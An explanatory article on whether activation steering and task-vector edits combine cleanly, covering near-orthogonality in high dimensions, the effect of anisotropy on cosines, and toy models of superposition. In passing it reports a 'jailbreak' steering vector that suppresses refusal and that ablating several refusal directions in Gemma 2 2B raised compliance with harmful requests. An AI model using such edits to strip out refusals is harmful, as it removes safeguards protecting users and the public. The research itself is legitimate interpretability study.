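# When Edits to a Language Model's Behavior Combine Without Interfering: Near-Orthogonality in Steering, Task Vectors and Superposition

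## What does it mean for two edits to a model to compose?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. Training sets the network's *weights*, numbers that then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The network uses them to compute new numbers, its *activations*, for each prompt as the text passes through its layers. Here, an *edit* means adding a vector (an ordered list of numbers) to a trained model's activations or weights to change its behavior. Adding a vector to the activations is called *steering*, and adding one to the weights is called *task arithmetic*.

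One edit might shorten a model's answers and another might make it refuse fewer requests. Anyone who deploys a model is likely to want several changes at once, and the easiest way to get them is to add the edits' vectors together. Roughly, edits compose when their sum does what each edit did separately, without causing new damage. People often argue that this should usually work because almost any two directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

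### Activations, weights and angles

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that share a running activation vector for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel in which each layer takes its input through a linear projection and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Because layers add their outputs to the stream, a vector that a researcher adds reaches later layers in the same form as an earlier layer's output.

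The weights change only through training. Fine-tuning is a further round of training that adjusts a pre-trained model's weights using a narrower set of examples.

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for parallel vectors, 0 for orthogonal ones (at right angles) and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are orthogonal because their dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. "Near-orthogonal" means a cosine close to 0. A cosine of 0.05 between two edits is negligible, but small overlaps with the same sign add up. If a hundred edits of equal length each have a cosine of 0.05 with a given direction, together they push along it five times as hard as one edit of that length aimed straight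 at it.

### Two ways to edit a model

Steering replaces an activation h at some layer with

h' = h + a·v

where v is the steering vector and the number a sets the strength. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, get v from multiple-choice questions. They run each question through the model twice, once ending in the answer letter that shows the behavior and once ending in the opposite letter, and subtract one activation from the other at the position of the letter. Averaging over hundreds of such pairs cancels much of what has nothing to do with the behavior. (An earlier method, by Turner and colleagues, used a single pair of prompts.) They then add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

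On Llama 2 13B Chat, a vector for corrigibility (here, the willingness to accept changes to oneself) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength +1 and lowered it to 0.45 at strength −1. But on the same kind of test, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the score, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Large strengths also made the model's free-form text worse.

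Task arithmetic has the same form, one level down:

θ' = θ0 + a·τ

Here θ0 is all the pre-trained weights, written as one long vector, and τ is the task vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define τ as the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained weights, so a = 1 gives exactly the fine-tuned model. They choose a using held-out data. A negative a moves the model away from what fine-tuning taught it. For example, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

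Suppose a layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing W to W + ΔW adds ΔW·x to the output, so a weight edit shifts activations, as a steering vector does. The shift from a weight edit varies with the input, whereas a steering vector is the same for every input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) establishes that the two kinds of edit are equivalent to first order, meaning for small changes, and notes that the equivalence may break when the changes are large. Findings about one kind of edit are therefore a reasonable guide to the other when edits are small, and a weaker guide when they are large.

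Steering belongs to a wider practice called representation engineering. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) describe it as the study of patterns of activation across many neurons, whereas much other interpretability work traces individual neurons and their connections. It has two parts. In *reading*, a researcher finds a direction that tracks a concept such as honesty, and takes the dot product of an activation with that direction to estimate how strongly the concept is present. In *control*, the researcher adds or subtracts the direction, or removes the activation's component along it. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, treats reading as the first step and control as the second. The terms are used loosely, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives "activation engineering" as another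 name for representation engineering. Zou and colleagues caution that a direction that works for reading may not work for control. A direction can correlate with a trait without the model using it to produce that trait.

### The argument from near-orthogonality

The simplest way to combine steering vectors at one layer is to add them in a weighted sum. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) uses this method as a baseline, with one vector per behavior, each multiplied by 3.0 and added at layer 10.

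1. A trait corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space.
2. Directions for unrelated traits are nearly orthogonal.
3. An edit along one direction does not disturb what the model represents along an orthogonal one.
4. So edits for unrelated traits can be summed, and each will have the effect it has alone.

Researchers tend to link orthogonality to composition tentatively. Ilharco and colleagues observe that task vectors for different tasks are typically close to orthogonal, and "speculate" that this lets them be added with minimal interference. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, write that orthogonality "may be a prerequisite" for composing steering vectors. This is a different claim, because a prerequisite is necessary for composition, while the argument above needs orthogonality to be sufficient.

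The idea that traits correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates a formal version due to Park and colleagues. In this version, a vector represents an attribute if moving any context's representation along it makes that attribute more likely without changing the probability of any "causally separable" attribute. Roughly, two attributes are causally separable if they can vary independently, as a text's language and topic can. The definition therefore assumes that the vector has no side effects on separable attributes, which is a good part of what the argument is meant to show. A vector found by averaging differences between examples is not guaranteed to meet this definition, because it captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, including anything that varies along with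 the trait.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies only on a weak version, that approximate linear structure is stable and widespread enough for interventions to work in practice. Supporting this version requires behavioral evidence that an extracted vector changes its intended trait on most inputs and changes little else.

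Directions for unrelated concepts are likely to be nearly orthogonal, partly because random directions in a high-dimensional space almost always have small cosines. They cannot all be exactly orthogonal if a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which *How to track your tangent space* (2026) notes researchers generally suppose. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in trained models, semantically unrelated concepts tend to have almost orthogonal vectors in the space a model uses to score output tokens. The paper calls this surprising because training does not single out the ordinary dot product.

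The angles between a model's token vectors can change without any change in its behavior. At its last step, a model scores each token by the dot product λ·γ, where λ summarizes the context and γ belongs to the token. If we replace every γ by Aγ and every λ by A⁻ᵀλ, where A is any invertible matrix, the two changes cancel and every score stays the same. But the angles between the token vectors can change. For example, if A keeps (1, 0) where it is and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1), two orthogonal vectors become vectors with cosine 0.71. One response is to choose a better-motivated inner product. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the *causal inner product*, which adjusts for how the vectors vary together and tends to make independent concepts orthogonal. The premise that edits are nearly orthogonal therefore needs measured angles between real edits, with the inner product stated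 and random vectors for comparison.

**Orthogonal edits as harmless to each other.** The appeal here is a line of algebra. Suppose a model detects some trait by taking the dot product of its activation with a direction r, and an edit adds a·v. Then

r·(h + a·v) = r·h + a(r·v)

and if r and v are orthogonal, the last term vanishes. The reading of r is exactly what it was. Elhage and colleagues make a related point about a transformer's own parts: attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, can write to separate subspaces of the residual stream and so not interact.

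All of that is true at the layer where the edit is added. Later layers process the altered activation nonlinearly, so orthogonal edits can still affect each other there. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Kang and colleagues add the language vector at layer 6 and the jailbreak vector, which suppresses refusal, at layer 14. Eight layers have already processed the first edit by the time the second is added, so the cosine between two vectors extracted at a single depth does not describe their interaction very well.

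The premise is even shakier for weights. The network never takes the dot product of its weights with a task vector, so the algebra above has no direct counterpart. Researchers could test the premise by making one edit and checking what happens to the other trait's representation in later layers. For task vectors, they could check whether each one changes outputs only on its own task's inputs.

Only experiments that apply the edits together can test the conclusion. Ostermann and colleagues define composability as whether adaptations can be combined "without harmful interactions". They say researchers rarely measure it directly, and they rate it as mixed or underexplored for all three families of steering methods they review.

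### Side effects and interactions

When a combined edit goes wrong, there are two quite different things that may have happened, and a small piece of bookkeeping separates them. Choose a behavior t and a way to score it. Write S_t(0) for the unedited model's score and S_t(u) for its score under edit u. The effect of the edit is the change in score:

E_t(u) = S_t(u) − S_t(0)

For two edits u and v,

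E_t(u+v) = E_t(u) + E_t(v) + I_t(u,v)

where I_t(u,v) = S_t(u+v) − S_t(u) − S_t(v) + S_t(0). Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, use this identity for losses (error scores, where lower is better) on merged models. It needs no assumptions about the model, because I_t is by definition whatever the separate effects leave unexplained. It also covers steering at two different layers, if u+v is taken to mean "apply both".

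If edit u changes a behavior that it was not meant to change, that part of E_t(u) is a *side effect*, and it occurs with or without v. The *interaction*, I_t, appears only when both edits are present. In an invented example with scores out of 100, edit u should make answers shorter, edit v should make them more formal, and accuracy should stay the same.

| Behavior (invented scores) | No edit | u alone | v alone | Both | Effect of u | Effect of v | Interaction |
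|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 40 | 70 | 38 | 68 | +30 | −2 | 0 |
| Formality | 50 | 45 | 80 | 63 | −5 | +30 | −12 |
| Accuracy | 90 | 84 | 82 | 76 | −6 | −8 | 0 |

The two edits interact on formality. Their separate effects predict a score of 75, but the combined model scores 63, and testing either edit alone would not have revealed the 12-point shortfall. Accuracy falls by 14 points even though the edits are perfectly additive there. Additivity is useful because it makes the effect of combining edits predictable, but the predicted effect can still be bad. *Clean composition* requires both small side effects and small interactions on every behavior measured.

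Ji and colleagues give a starker example. Let an edit be a point (x, y), let task A score x − 2y and let task B score y − 2x. The edit (ε, 0) improves task A by ε, and (0, ε) improves task B by ε, but each lowers the other task's score by 2ε. Applying both therefore leaves each task ε below where it started, and averaging them leaves each task ε/2 below. This happens even though the edits are exactly orthogonal and, because the scores are linear, their interaction is exactly zero. Making ε smaller reduces the loss but doesn't turn it into a gain.

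Mean accuracy across tasks can rise even when accuracy on one of them falls. Ji and colleagues randomly perturbed the weights of several models, kept versions that improved particular tasks, and averaged the best version for one task with the best for another. Over 525 such combinations, mean accuracy on the two tasks rose by 0.36 percentage points, but accuracy on the worse-off task of each pair fell by 0.33 points on average. At least one task got worse in 57.9% of the combinations.

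The size of the interaction term depends on the scale of the score. Suppose each of two edits raises a refusal rate from 60% to 90%. Adding the effects predicts 120%, but the rate can't exceed 100%, so the interaction is −20 points even if the model with both edits refuses every request, and lower if it doesn't. A score with no ceiling, such as log-odds, might show no interaction for the same model. The size of the combined edit also matters. The sum of two orthogonal vectors of equal length is about 1.41 times as long as either, so the combined edit changes the model more than either edit alone, and some of what looks like a conflict between two traits may be damage that any edit of that size would do. A fair test therefore includes a single edit, or a random one, of the same length as the combined edit.

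### Orthogonal vectors, independent representations, independent behavior

Orthogonality is a property of two vectors under a chosen dot product, so anyone who has the vectors can check it without running the model again. People often go from saying that the vectors are orthogonal to saying that the edits are independent, which can mean two things.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) defines independence of internal representations using ablation, which removes an activation's component along a direction. Two directions are *representationally independent* if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer examined. This test detects disturbances in later layers that comparing the two vectors alone would miss. Steering with a large added vector is a different intervention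 from ablation, so two directions that pass the test could in principle still interfere when both are used for steering.

Two edits are behaviorally independent if, in the model's outputs, each leaves the other's target alone and the interaction between them is small. Representational independence does not guarantee this. Wollschläger and colleagues found several representationally independent directions in the same model that all controlled refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together made the model comply with harmful requests more often. Behavioral independence also does not require orthogonal vectors. The change of coordinates described earlier raised the cosine between two vectors from 0 to 0.71 without changing any of the model's outputs.

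## Why are directions in a high-dimensional space nearly orthogonal?

Arguments for near-orthogonality usually start from a theorem about random vectors. The theorem is easy to prove, but its strength depends on how small a cosine must be to count as "nearly" orthogonal. It also assumes that the vectors point in random directions, which isn't true of the vectors researchers extract from a model.

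### Two random directions

If two unit vectors u and v are drawn at random in d dimensions, with every direction equally likely, their cosine is the dot product u·v. Rotating the space doesn't change the angle between them, so we can rotate it until v lies along the first axis. The cosine is then u₁, the first coordinate of u.

Since u and −u are equally likely, u₁ averages 0. The squares of u's d coordinates add up to 1 because u has length 1. All the coordinates behave alike on average, so each square averages 1/d. The cosine u₁ therefore has mean 0, variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) uses the same symmetry argument in showing that random high-dimensional vectors are "almost always almost orthogonal".

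The typical cosine between two random directions is 0.58 in three dimensions. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, it is only 1/64, or about 0.016, so the typical angle is within one degree of a right angle.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, show that the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions has a density proportional to (sin θ)^(d−2). In two dimensions the exponent is 0, so every angle is equally likely, but in 4,096 dimensions it is 4,094. At 84.3°, where the cosine is 0.1, sin θ is 0.995, and raising it to that power makes the density about a billionth of its value at 90°.

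A simpler formula bounds the chance that a cosine exceeds some tolerance e (a small number such as 0.1):

P(|cos| > e) ≤ 2·exp(−d·e²/2)

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, use a short proof for vectors whose entries are all +1/√d or −1/√d, with random signs. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of d independent terms, each +1/d or −1/d, so it is large only if many more terms have one sign than the other. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent bounded terms is far from its mean, gives the formula. The same bound holds when every direction is equally likely. At d = 4,096, the chance of a cosine beyond 0.05 is at most 1.2%, and the chance of one beyond 0.1 is at most about 1 in 400 million.

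### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit?

*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) proves that at most d vectors can be exactly orthogonal in d dimensions. Suppose a weighted sum of orthogonal unit vectors equals zero. Taking its dot product with any one of them leaves only that vector's weight, so every weight must be zero. This means none of the vectors is a weighted sum of the others, and a d-dimensional space can contain at most d such vectors. Allowing small overlaps makes it possible to fit more vectors, but the number of dimensions stays the same. Among 4,097 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, at least one is a weighted sum of the others. If each direction is an edit, some combination of the other edits would reproduce that one exactly.

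To count how many vectors fit at tolerance e, draw N of them at random. They form N(N−1)/2 pairs. The chance that at least one pair exceeds the tolerance is no more than the sum of the separate chances (this is the union bound), which comes to less than N²·exp(−d·e²/2). As long as that number is below 1, some set of N vectors must have every cosine within the tolerance. This works up to

N = exp(d·e²/4)

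which is where the phrase "exponentially many" comes from. At d = 4,096 and e = 0.1, the formula gives about 28,000 vectors. At e = 0.2 it gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. At e = 0.05 it gives 13, which is useless, because the 4,096 coordinate axes are exactly orthogonal anyway. The tolerance enters the exponent squared, so halving it divides the exponent by four. Random draws overtake the axes only at a tolerance of about 0.09.

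Most of this limit comes from drawing the vectors at random, not from the union bound. Cai and colleagues show that the largest cosine among n random vectors in d dimensions is about √(4·ln(n)/d), which is the same formula solved for the cosine. The bound is a little pessimistic for small sets (at a tolerance of 0.05, it gives 13 vectors where a normal approximation gives about 39), but only small random sets are likely to stay within that tolerance.

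Interpretability researchers often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma for the claim that exponentially many nearly orthogonal directions fit in a high-dimensional space, as in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). The lemma is about distances. In the version used in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025), any k points can be mapped linearly into n dimensions without changing any squared distance between them by more than a fraction ε, provided that n > 8·ln(k)/ε². If the points are the origin and a set of orthogonal unit vectors, the map keeps the vectors' lengths close to 1 and the angles between them close to 90°. So k can again grow exponentially with n, and the tolerance ε again appears squared.

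But the lemma preserves distances among any set of points, and this generality weakens its guarantee. At d = 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.1, it guarantees only two nearly orthogonal vectors, while the direct argument guarantees 28,000. Luisto estimates that at this tolerance the lemma guarantees more vectors than there are coordinate axes only above roughly 30,000 dimensions, which exceeds the width of most language models.

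For the same limit on cosine similarity, a careful arrangement can fit far more vectors than a random one. In 4,096 dimensions, the coordinate axes and a second orthogonal basis whose entries are all ±1/64 (the rows of a scaled Hadamard matrix) together give 8,192 vectors with no cosine larger than 1/64. Luisto used numerical optimization to find 8,000 vectors in 768 dimensions with no cosine beyond 0.083, a limit at which the random-draw formula guarantees only three vectors. A trained network might find arrangements like these, as the theory of superposition proposes, but their near-orthogonality would then result from training rather than from the theorem about random vectors.

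At very small tolerances, the number of vectors can grow only in proportion to d, even in the best arrangement. An appendix to a number-theory paper, *Zeros of Rankin-Selberg L-functions at the edge of the critical strip* (2018), notes that this limit applies when every cosine is at most 1/(2√d), which is about 0.008 for d = 4,096.

### Small overlaps add up

Suppose a researcher applies k edits of unit length in random directions and then reads the activation along the direction of one of them. That edit contributes 1 to the reading. Each of the others contributes its cosine with that direction, a random number with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Variances of independent numbers add, so the total disturbance has a typical size of

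√((k−1)/d)

With 100 edits in 4,096 dimensions, the typical disturbance is √(99/4,096), or 0.155, which is about ten times the typical cosine of a single pair. With 1,000 edits it is 0.49. The disturbance varies by direction, and about five of the 100 directions will be off by more than 0.31. These disturbances are the edits' side effects added together. The edits don't interact yet at the layer where they go in, because the readings there are linear.

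The square root comes from cancellation between positive and negative overlaps. Without cancellation, 99 overlaps of 1/64 would add up to 1.55. Among k directions, an average cosine of m contributes (k−1)·m to the total. A slight bias toward positive or negative cosines can therefore matter more than a much wider scatter around zero, and the average absolute cosine alone doesn't distinguish the two.

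### Vectors from data are not random draws

The theorem assumes that every direction is equally likely, but activations in real models are *anisotropic*, meaning that they favor some directions over others, often strongly. In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the average cosine between a model's representations of unrelated questions exceeds 0.90 for several Qwen models. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.75 between random text activations in the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles both text and images. The 1/√d formula gives 0.016 for that model.

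The effect varies between model families. Chen and colleagues measured it in the key and query vectors that attention heads compare. In Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, the average key points in a direction substantially opposite to the average query, with cosines between −0.58 and −0.73 in the layers tested. In Qwen3 8B, the cosines are between −0.15 and 0.07.

High cosines between raw activations overstate the problem for steering, though. They come largely from a component that all activations share, and a steering vector is a difference between activations, so the shared component mostly cancels. What remains is the uneven spread of activations around their average. Here the useful measure is the *participation ratio*. Find the principal components of the activations (perpendicular directions, ranked by how much of the variance lies along each) and call the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on.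 Then

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If the variance is spread equally over m directions and is zero elsewhere, PR equals m.

The participation ratio replaces d in the earlier formulas. If we draw two activations x and y independently and subtract the mean from each, their dot product has mean 0 and variance Σλᵢ², and the product of their squared lengths is about (Σλᵢ)². The variance of their cosine is therefore roughly Σλᵢ²/(Σλᵢ)², which is 1/PR. When activations vary equally in all directions, PR equals d and the variance is roughly 1/d, as before.

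Published participation ratios are far below the width of the model. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models with a residual stream 768 wide. The participation ratio was about 10 to 25 in the middle layers and 70 or more at the last. A few outlier coordinates can lower it further. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two principal components account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where they reach about 8,000. Models without such outliers, like Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of components.

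A wider model does not necessarily have more room for nearly orthogonal directions, either. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) covers eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and the participation ratios of the subspaces it examines do not rise with model width.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied how each layer of a transformer partly undoes what the layer before it wrote. To measure the cosines that would arise by chance, they compared the outputs of adjacent layers of Llama 3.1 8B on *different* tokens, where one layer could not be responding to the other. These cosines had a standard deviation of 0.0327, about twice the theoretical 0.0156. An isotropic space with that spread would have 1/0.0327², or about 937, dimensions. This fits with their finding that 500 to 800 principal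 components explain 80% of the variance in a layer's output.

Redoing the earlier calculations with these values gives quite different answers:

| | Isotropic, d = 4,096 | Llama 3.1 8B, spread from Patrawala and colleagues (about 937 dimensions) | Small models of Oskin, middle layers (about 25 dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine | 0.016 | 0.033 | 0.20 |
| Chance of a cosine beyond 0.1 | under 1 in a billion | about 0.2% | about 60% |
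| Random vectors guaranteed to fit at tolerance 0.1 | 28,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Typical disturbance from 99 other unit edits | 0.155 | 0.33 | 2.0 |

In the first row of the middle column, the typical cosine only doubles, but the exponential reduces the number of vectors from 28,000 to 10. The average cosine in that measurement was also slightly negative, at −0.00375. If a hundred edits shared that average, the bias alone would add up to −0.37 along each direction, which is larger than the random part.

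The last column is probably too pessimistic an estimate for edits. The participation ratio gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, but a model can still use the others. A steering vector for a subtle trait may lie mainly in low-variance directions, which offer more room than 25 dimensions would. Averaging over hundreds of examples also changes the distribution, so neither measured column describes steering vectors exactly. Both show how much the answer changes when activations replace idealized random vectors.

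*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) examines which small changes to an activation alter the model's prediction. At almost every layer, changes along the sensitive directions did orders of magnitude more harm than changes along the rest, and the effective number of sensitive directions stayed far below the model's width. An ordinary cosine, however, counts every direction equally. Two unit edits could each have 10% of their squared length in the sensitive directions, where they are parallel, and 90% in the insensitive directions, where they are orthogonal. Their cosine would be only 0.1, even though they would have nearly the same effect on the output.

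**Shared causes.** Formal writing tends to be polite, so examples chosen to show formality will also differ in politeness, and the steering vectors for formality and politeness will share a component. If that component makes up 10% of each vector's squared length and the rest is unrelated, the cosine is again about 0.1. A wider model would not reduce this overlap, because only chance overlap shrinks as 1/√d.

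### What should a measured cosine be compared with?

How strongly a cosine suggests that two vectors are related depends on the *null*, the distribution of cosines to expect when they are unrelated. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of 84°, which many people would call nearly orthogonal. But for random directions in 4,096 dimensions, it is 6.4 standard deviations from zero, which is very strong evidence that the two vectors have something in common. Against the spread that Patrawala and colleagues measured, it is about 3 standard deviations. In a space with 25 effective dimensions, it is only half a standard deviation, which is not meaningful evidence that the vectors are related.

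The isotropic null is even less informative for task vectors, where d is the number of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, 1/√d is about 0.000012, so a cosine of 0.01 between two task vectors would be more than 800 times the typical value for random directions. Nearly any shared tendency of fine-tuning could produce a cosine that large.

*SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing steering vectors, compares a vector with three kinds of random direction. Isotropic directions preserve only the scale. Random directions within the top eight principal components also preserve the part of the space where activations vary most. The third kind reuses the original pairs of examples, but flips the sign of each pair's difference at random before averaging again. This keeps the examples and the method of construction but removes any consistent link to the trait.

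To test two steering vectors, a researcher could make a thousand sign-flipped versions of each, compute the cosines between them and see where the real cosine falls among them. This is much fairer than comparing the real cosine with 1/√d, although, as *SteerCheck* points out for single vectors, a sign-flipped direction can still be partly aligned with the original. Simpler checks also help. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* estimates a baseline from unrelated questions, separately for each model and layer, and subtracts it from every cosine. Oskin warns that angles near 90° are easy to overinterpret without such a matched null.

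The cosine between two directions also depends on the choice of coordinates. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares directions that probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) learned in a model and its successor. In raw coordinates, the cosine for a single pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data the probes were trained on, because a few huge coordinates dominated it. The paper therefore divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before interpreting the cosine. Two versions of that scaling agreed to within 0.025 at every layer.

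By contrast, noise in the vectors moves the measured cosine toward zero. If half of each steering vector's squared length is sampling error, and the errors are unrelated, the measured cosine is only half the true one. Two badly estimated vectors can look orthogonal for that reason alone, so it is worth re-estimating each vector from a fresh sample and checking that its two estimates agree.

Even a comparison with a good null distribution shows only whether two vectors overlap more than unrelated ones would, not whether the overlap is harmless. If a cosine of 0.1 is ordinary for some layer, a unit edit along one vector still shifts the reading along the other by 0.1, and an edit ten times as strong shifts it by 1.

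## What happens when a network stores more features than it has dimensions?

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a sentence is in French. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more nearly orthogonal directions than dimensions, and *superposition* is the hypothesis that trained networks use this room to represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Some of the features' directions then have to overlap. Interpretability researchers had already speculated about superposition when Elhage and colleagues gave the idea its present form in *Toy Models of Superposition*, by producing it in tiny networks trained on artificial data.

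A network in superposition can tolerate the overlaps between its feature directions only if few features are active at a time. Applying several edits together can break that condition, so the edits may interfere even though superposition would fill a layer with nearly orthogonal directions.

### The toy model

The task is to squeeze n features into m dimensions, with n larger than m, and then recover them. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 (inactive) with probability S, the *sparsity*, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

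h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column Wᵢ for each feature, which is the feature's direction in the m-dimensional space. To recover the features, the network takes the dot product of h with each direction, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two features' directions, so this matrix contains all the overlaps. Training minimizes a weighted squared error,

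L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. The loss of this linear version behaves roughly like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The left-hand sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum grows as their directions overlap. Once m features fill the available dimensions, representing another would increase the right-hand sum by at least as much as it reduced the left-hand sum. The linear network therefore represents only the m most important features.

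With the ReLU, the outcome depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

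The arrangement changes abruptly. When the five features were equally important, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs once one feature was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, and the network dropped the rare feature. Larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, also formed opposite pairs and pentagons, along with triangles and tetrahedra. These groups tended to sit in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own group.

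### When does packing pay?

In the simplest case, a network has one dimension for two equally important features, each active with probability p = 1 − S. The network could give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average value of the other, which gives an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, the network could point the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If only x₁ is active, the two readings are ReLU(x₁) = x₁ and ReLU(−x₁) = 0, which are both correct. If both features are active, the smaller one is read as 0 and the larger one is read too low by the smaller one's value. The error in that case averages 1/3, and the case occurs with probability p², so the expected error is p²/3.

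At p = 0.05, packing both features into the dimension gives an error of 0.0008, while dropping one gives 0.016, about 19 times as much. At p = 1, packing gives an error of 0.33, four times the 0.083 from dropping one. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7.

With more features, the loss is a sum of terms for inputs with no active features, one active feature, two and so on, each weighted by how often such inputs occur. When features are sparse, the inputs with one active feature dominate. If feature i is active with value 1, its contribution to the error on an inactive feature j is

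Iⱼ·ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

When feature j is inactive, a negative overlap with an active feature causes no error, because the ReLU correctly sets j's reading to 0. A small positive overlap causes no error either if a slightly negative bias cancels it. But if feature j is also active, a negative overlap lowers a reading that should have been positive, and the ReLU can't correct this. Such errors are rare enough that training still produces overlapping features. With five features that are each active 5% of the time, as in the experiments with equally important features, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one and only 2.3% have two or more.

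### Two edits in the pentagon

Label the corners of the pentagon A to E in order. Let the directions have length 1, let the biases be zero, and start from h = 0. Switching on a feature means adding its direction to h, which is a steering edit of strength 1. Neighboring directions are 72° apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and all other pairs are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. The readings after the ReLU are:

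| Switched on | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| A and B | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching on neighbors A and B together works quite well. Both come out 31% too strong, but their side effects on C and E disappear, because each edit pushes down whichever of the two the other edit pushes up.

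Switching on A and C together gives each a reading of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while B, which neither edit was meant to produce, has the strongest reading at 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. B's reading is the sum of the two edits' side effects, so testing each edit alone would have predicted it. Those tests would not have revealed the drop in A and C. Edit C alone leaves A's reading at 0 because the ReLU sets negative values to 0. The negative overlap affects A's reading only when A is also active, so A's shortfall of 0.81 is entirely an interaction between the edits.

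Tuning the network more closely to single features makes this worse. Suppose we choose the bias and the length of the directions so that one feature at full strength gives a reading of exactly 1 and all the others give 0. This takes a bias of −0.45 and directions of length 1.20. Every edit now passes its own test perfectly at full strength. But if we switch on A and C together, both have a reading of 0, and B has a reading of 0.45. (The trained pentagons had only a slight negative bias, since a large one distorts features that are weakly active.)

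Making several edits at once can break the sparsity that the packing relied on. In the training data for the pentagon, two or more features were active on about one input in 44. Adding two feature directions at every token makes this condition constant, and training put little pressure on the network to handle it well.

How a network arranges features depends partly on which ones occur together in training. Elhage and colleagues found that features which always occurred together ended up orthogonal where there was room, while features which never occurred together ended up opposite each other. With two sets of ten co-occurring features and ten dimensions, each set formed its own nearly orthogonal basis. If language models are similar, edits for traits that often appear together in text should be safer to combine than edits for traits that almost never do. But people often want edits to get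 combinations that a model doesn't produce on its own. The prediction also concerns the network's own feature directions, and steering vectors for traits that often appear together may still overlap because of the examples used to extract them.

### From five features to thousands of dimensions

The pentagon's directions overlap far more than random directions in 4,096 dimensions, where two edits of ordinary strength would barely disturb each other's readings. In both cases, though, interference depends on how much is active at once, which includes the strength of the edits as well as their number.

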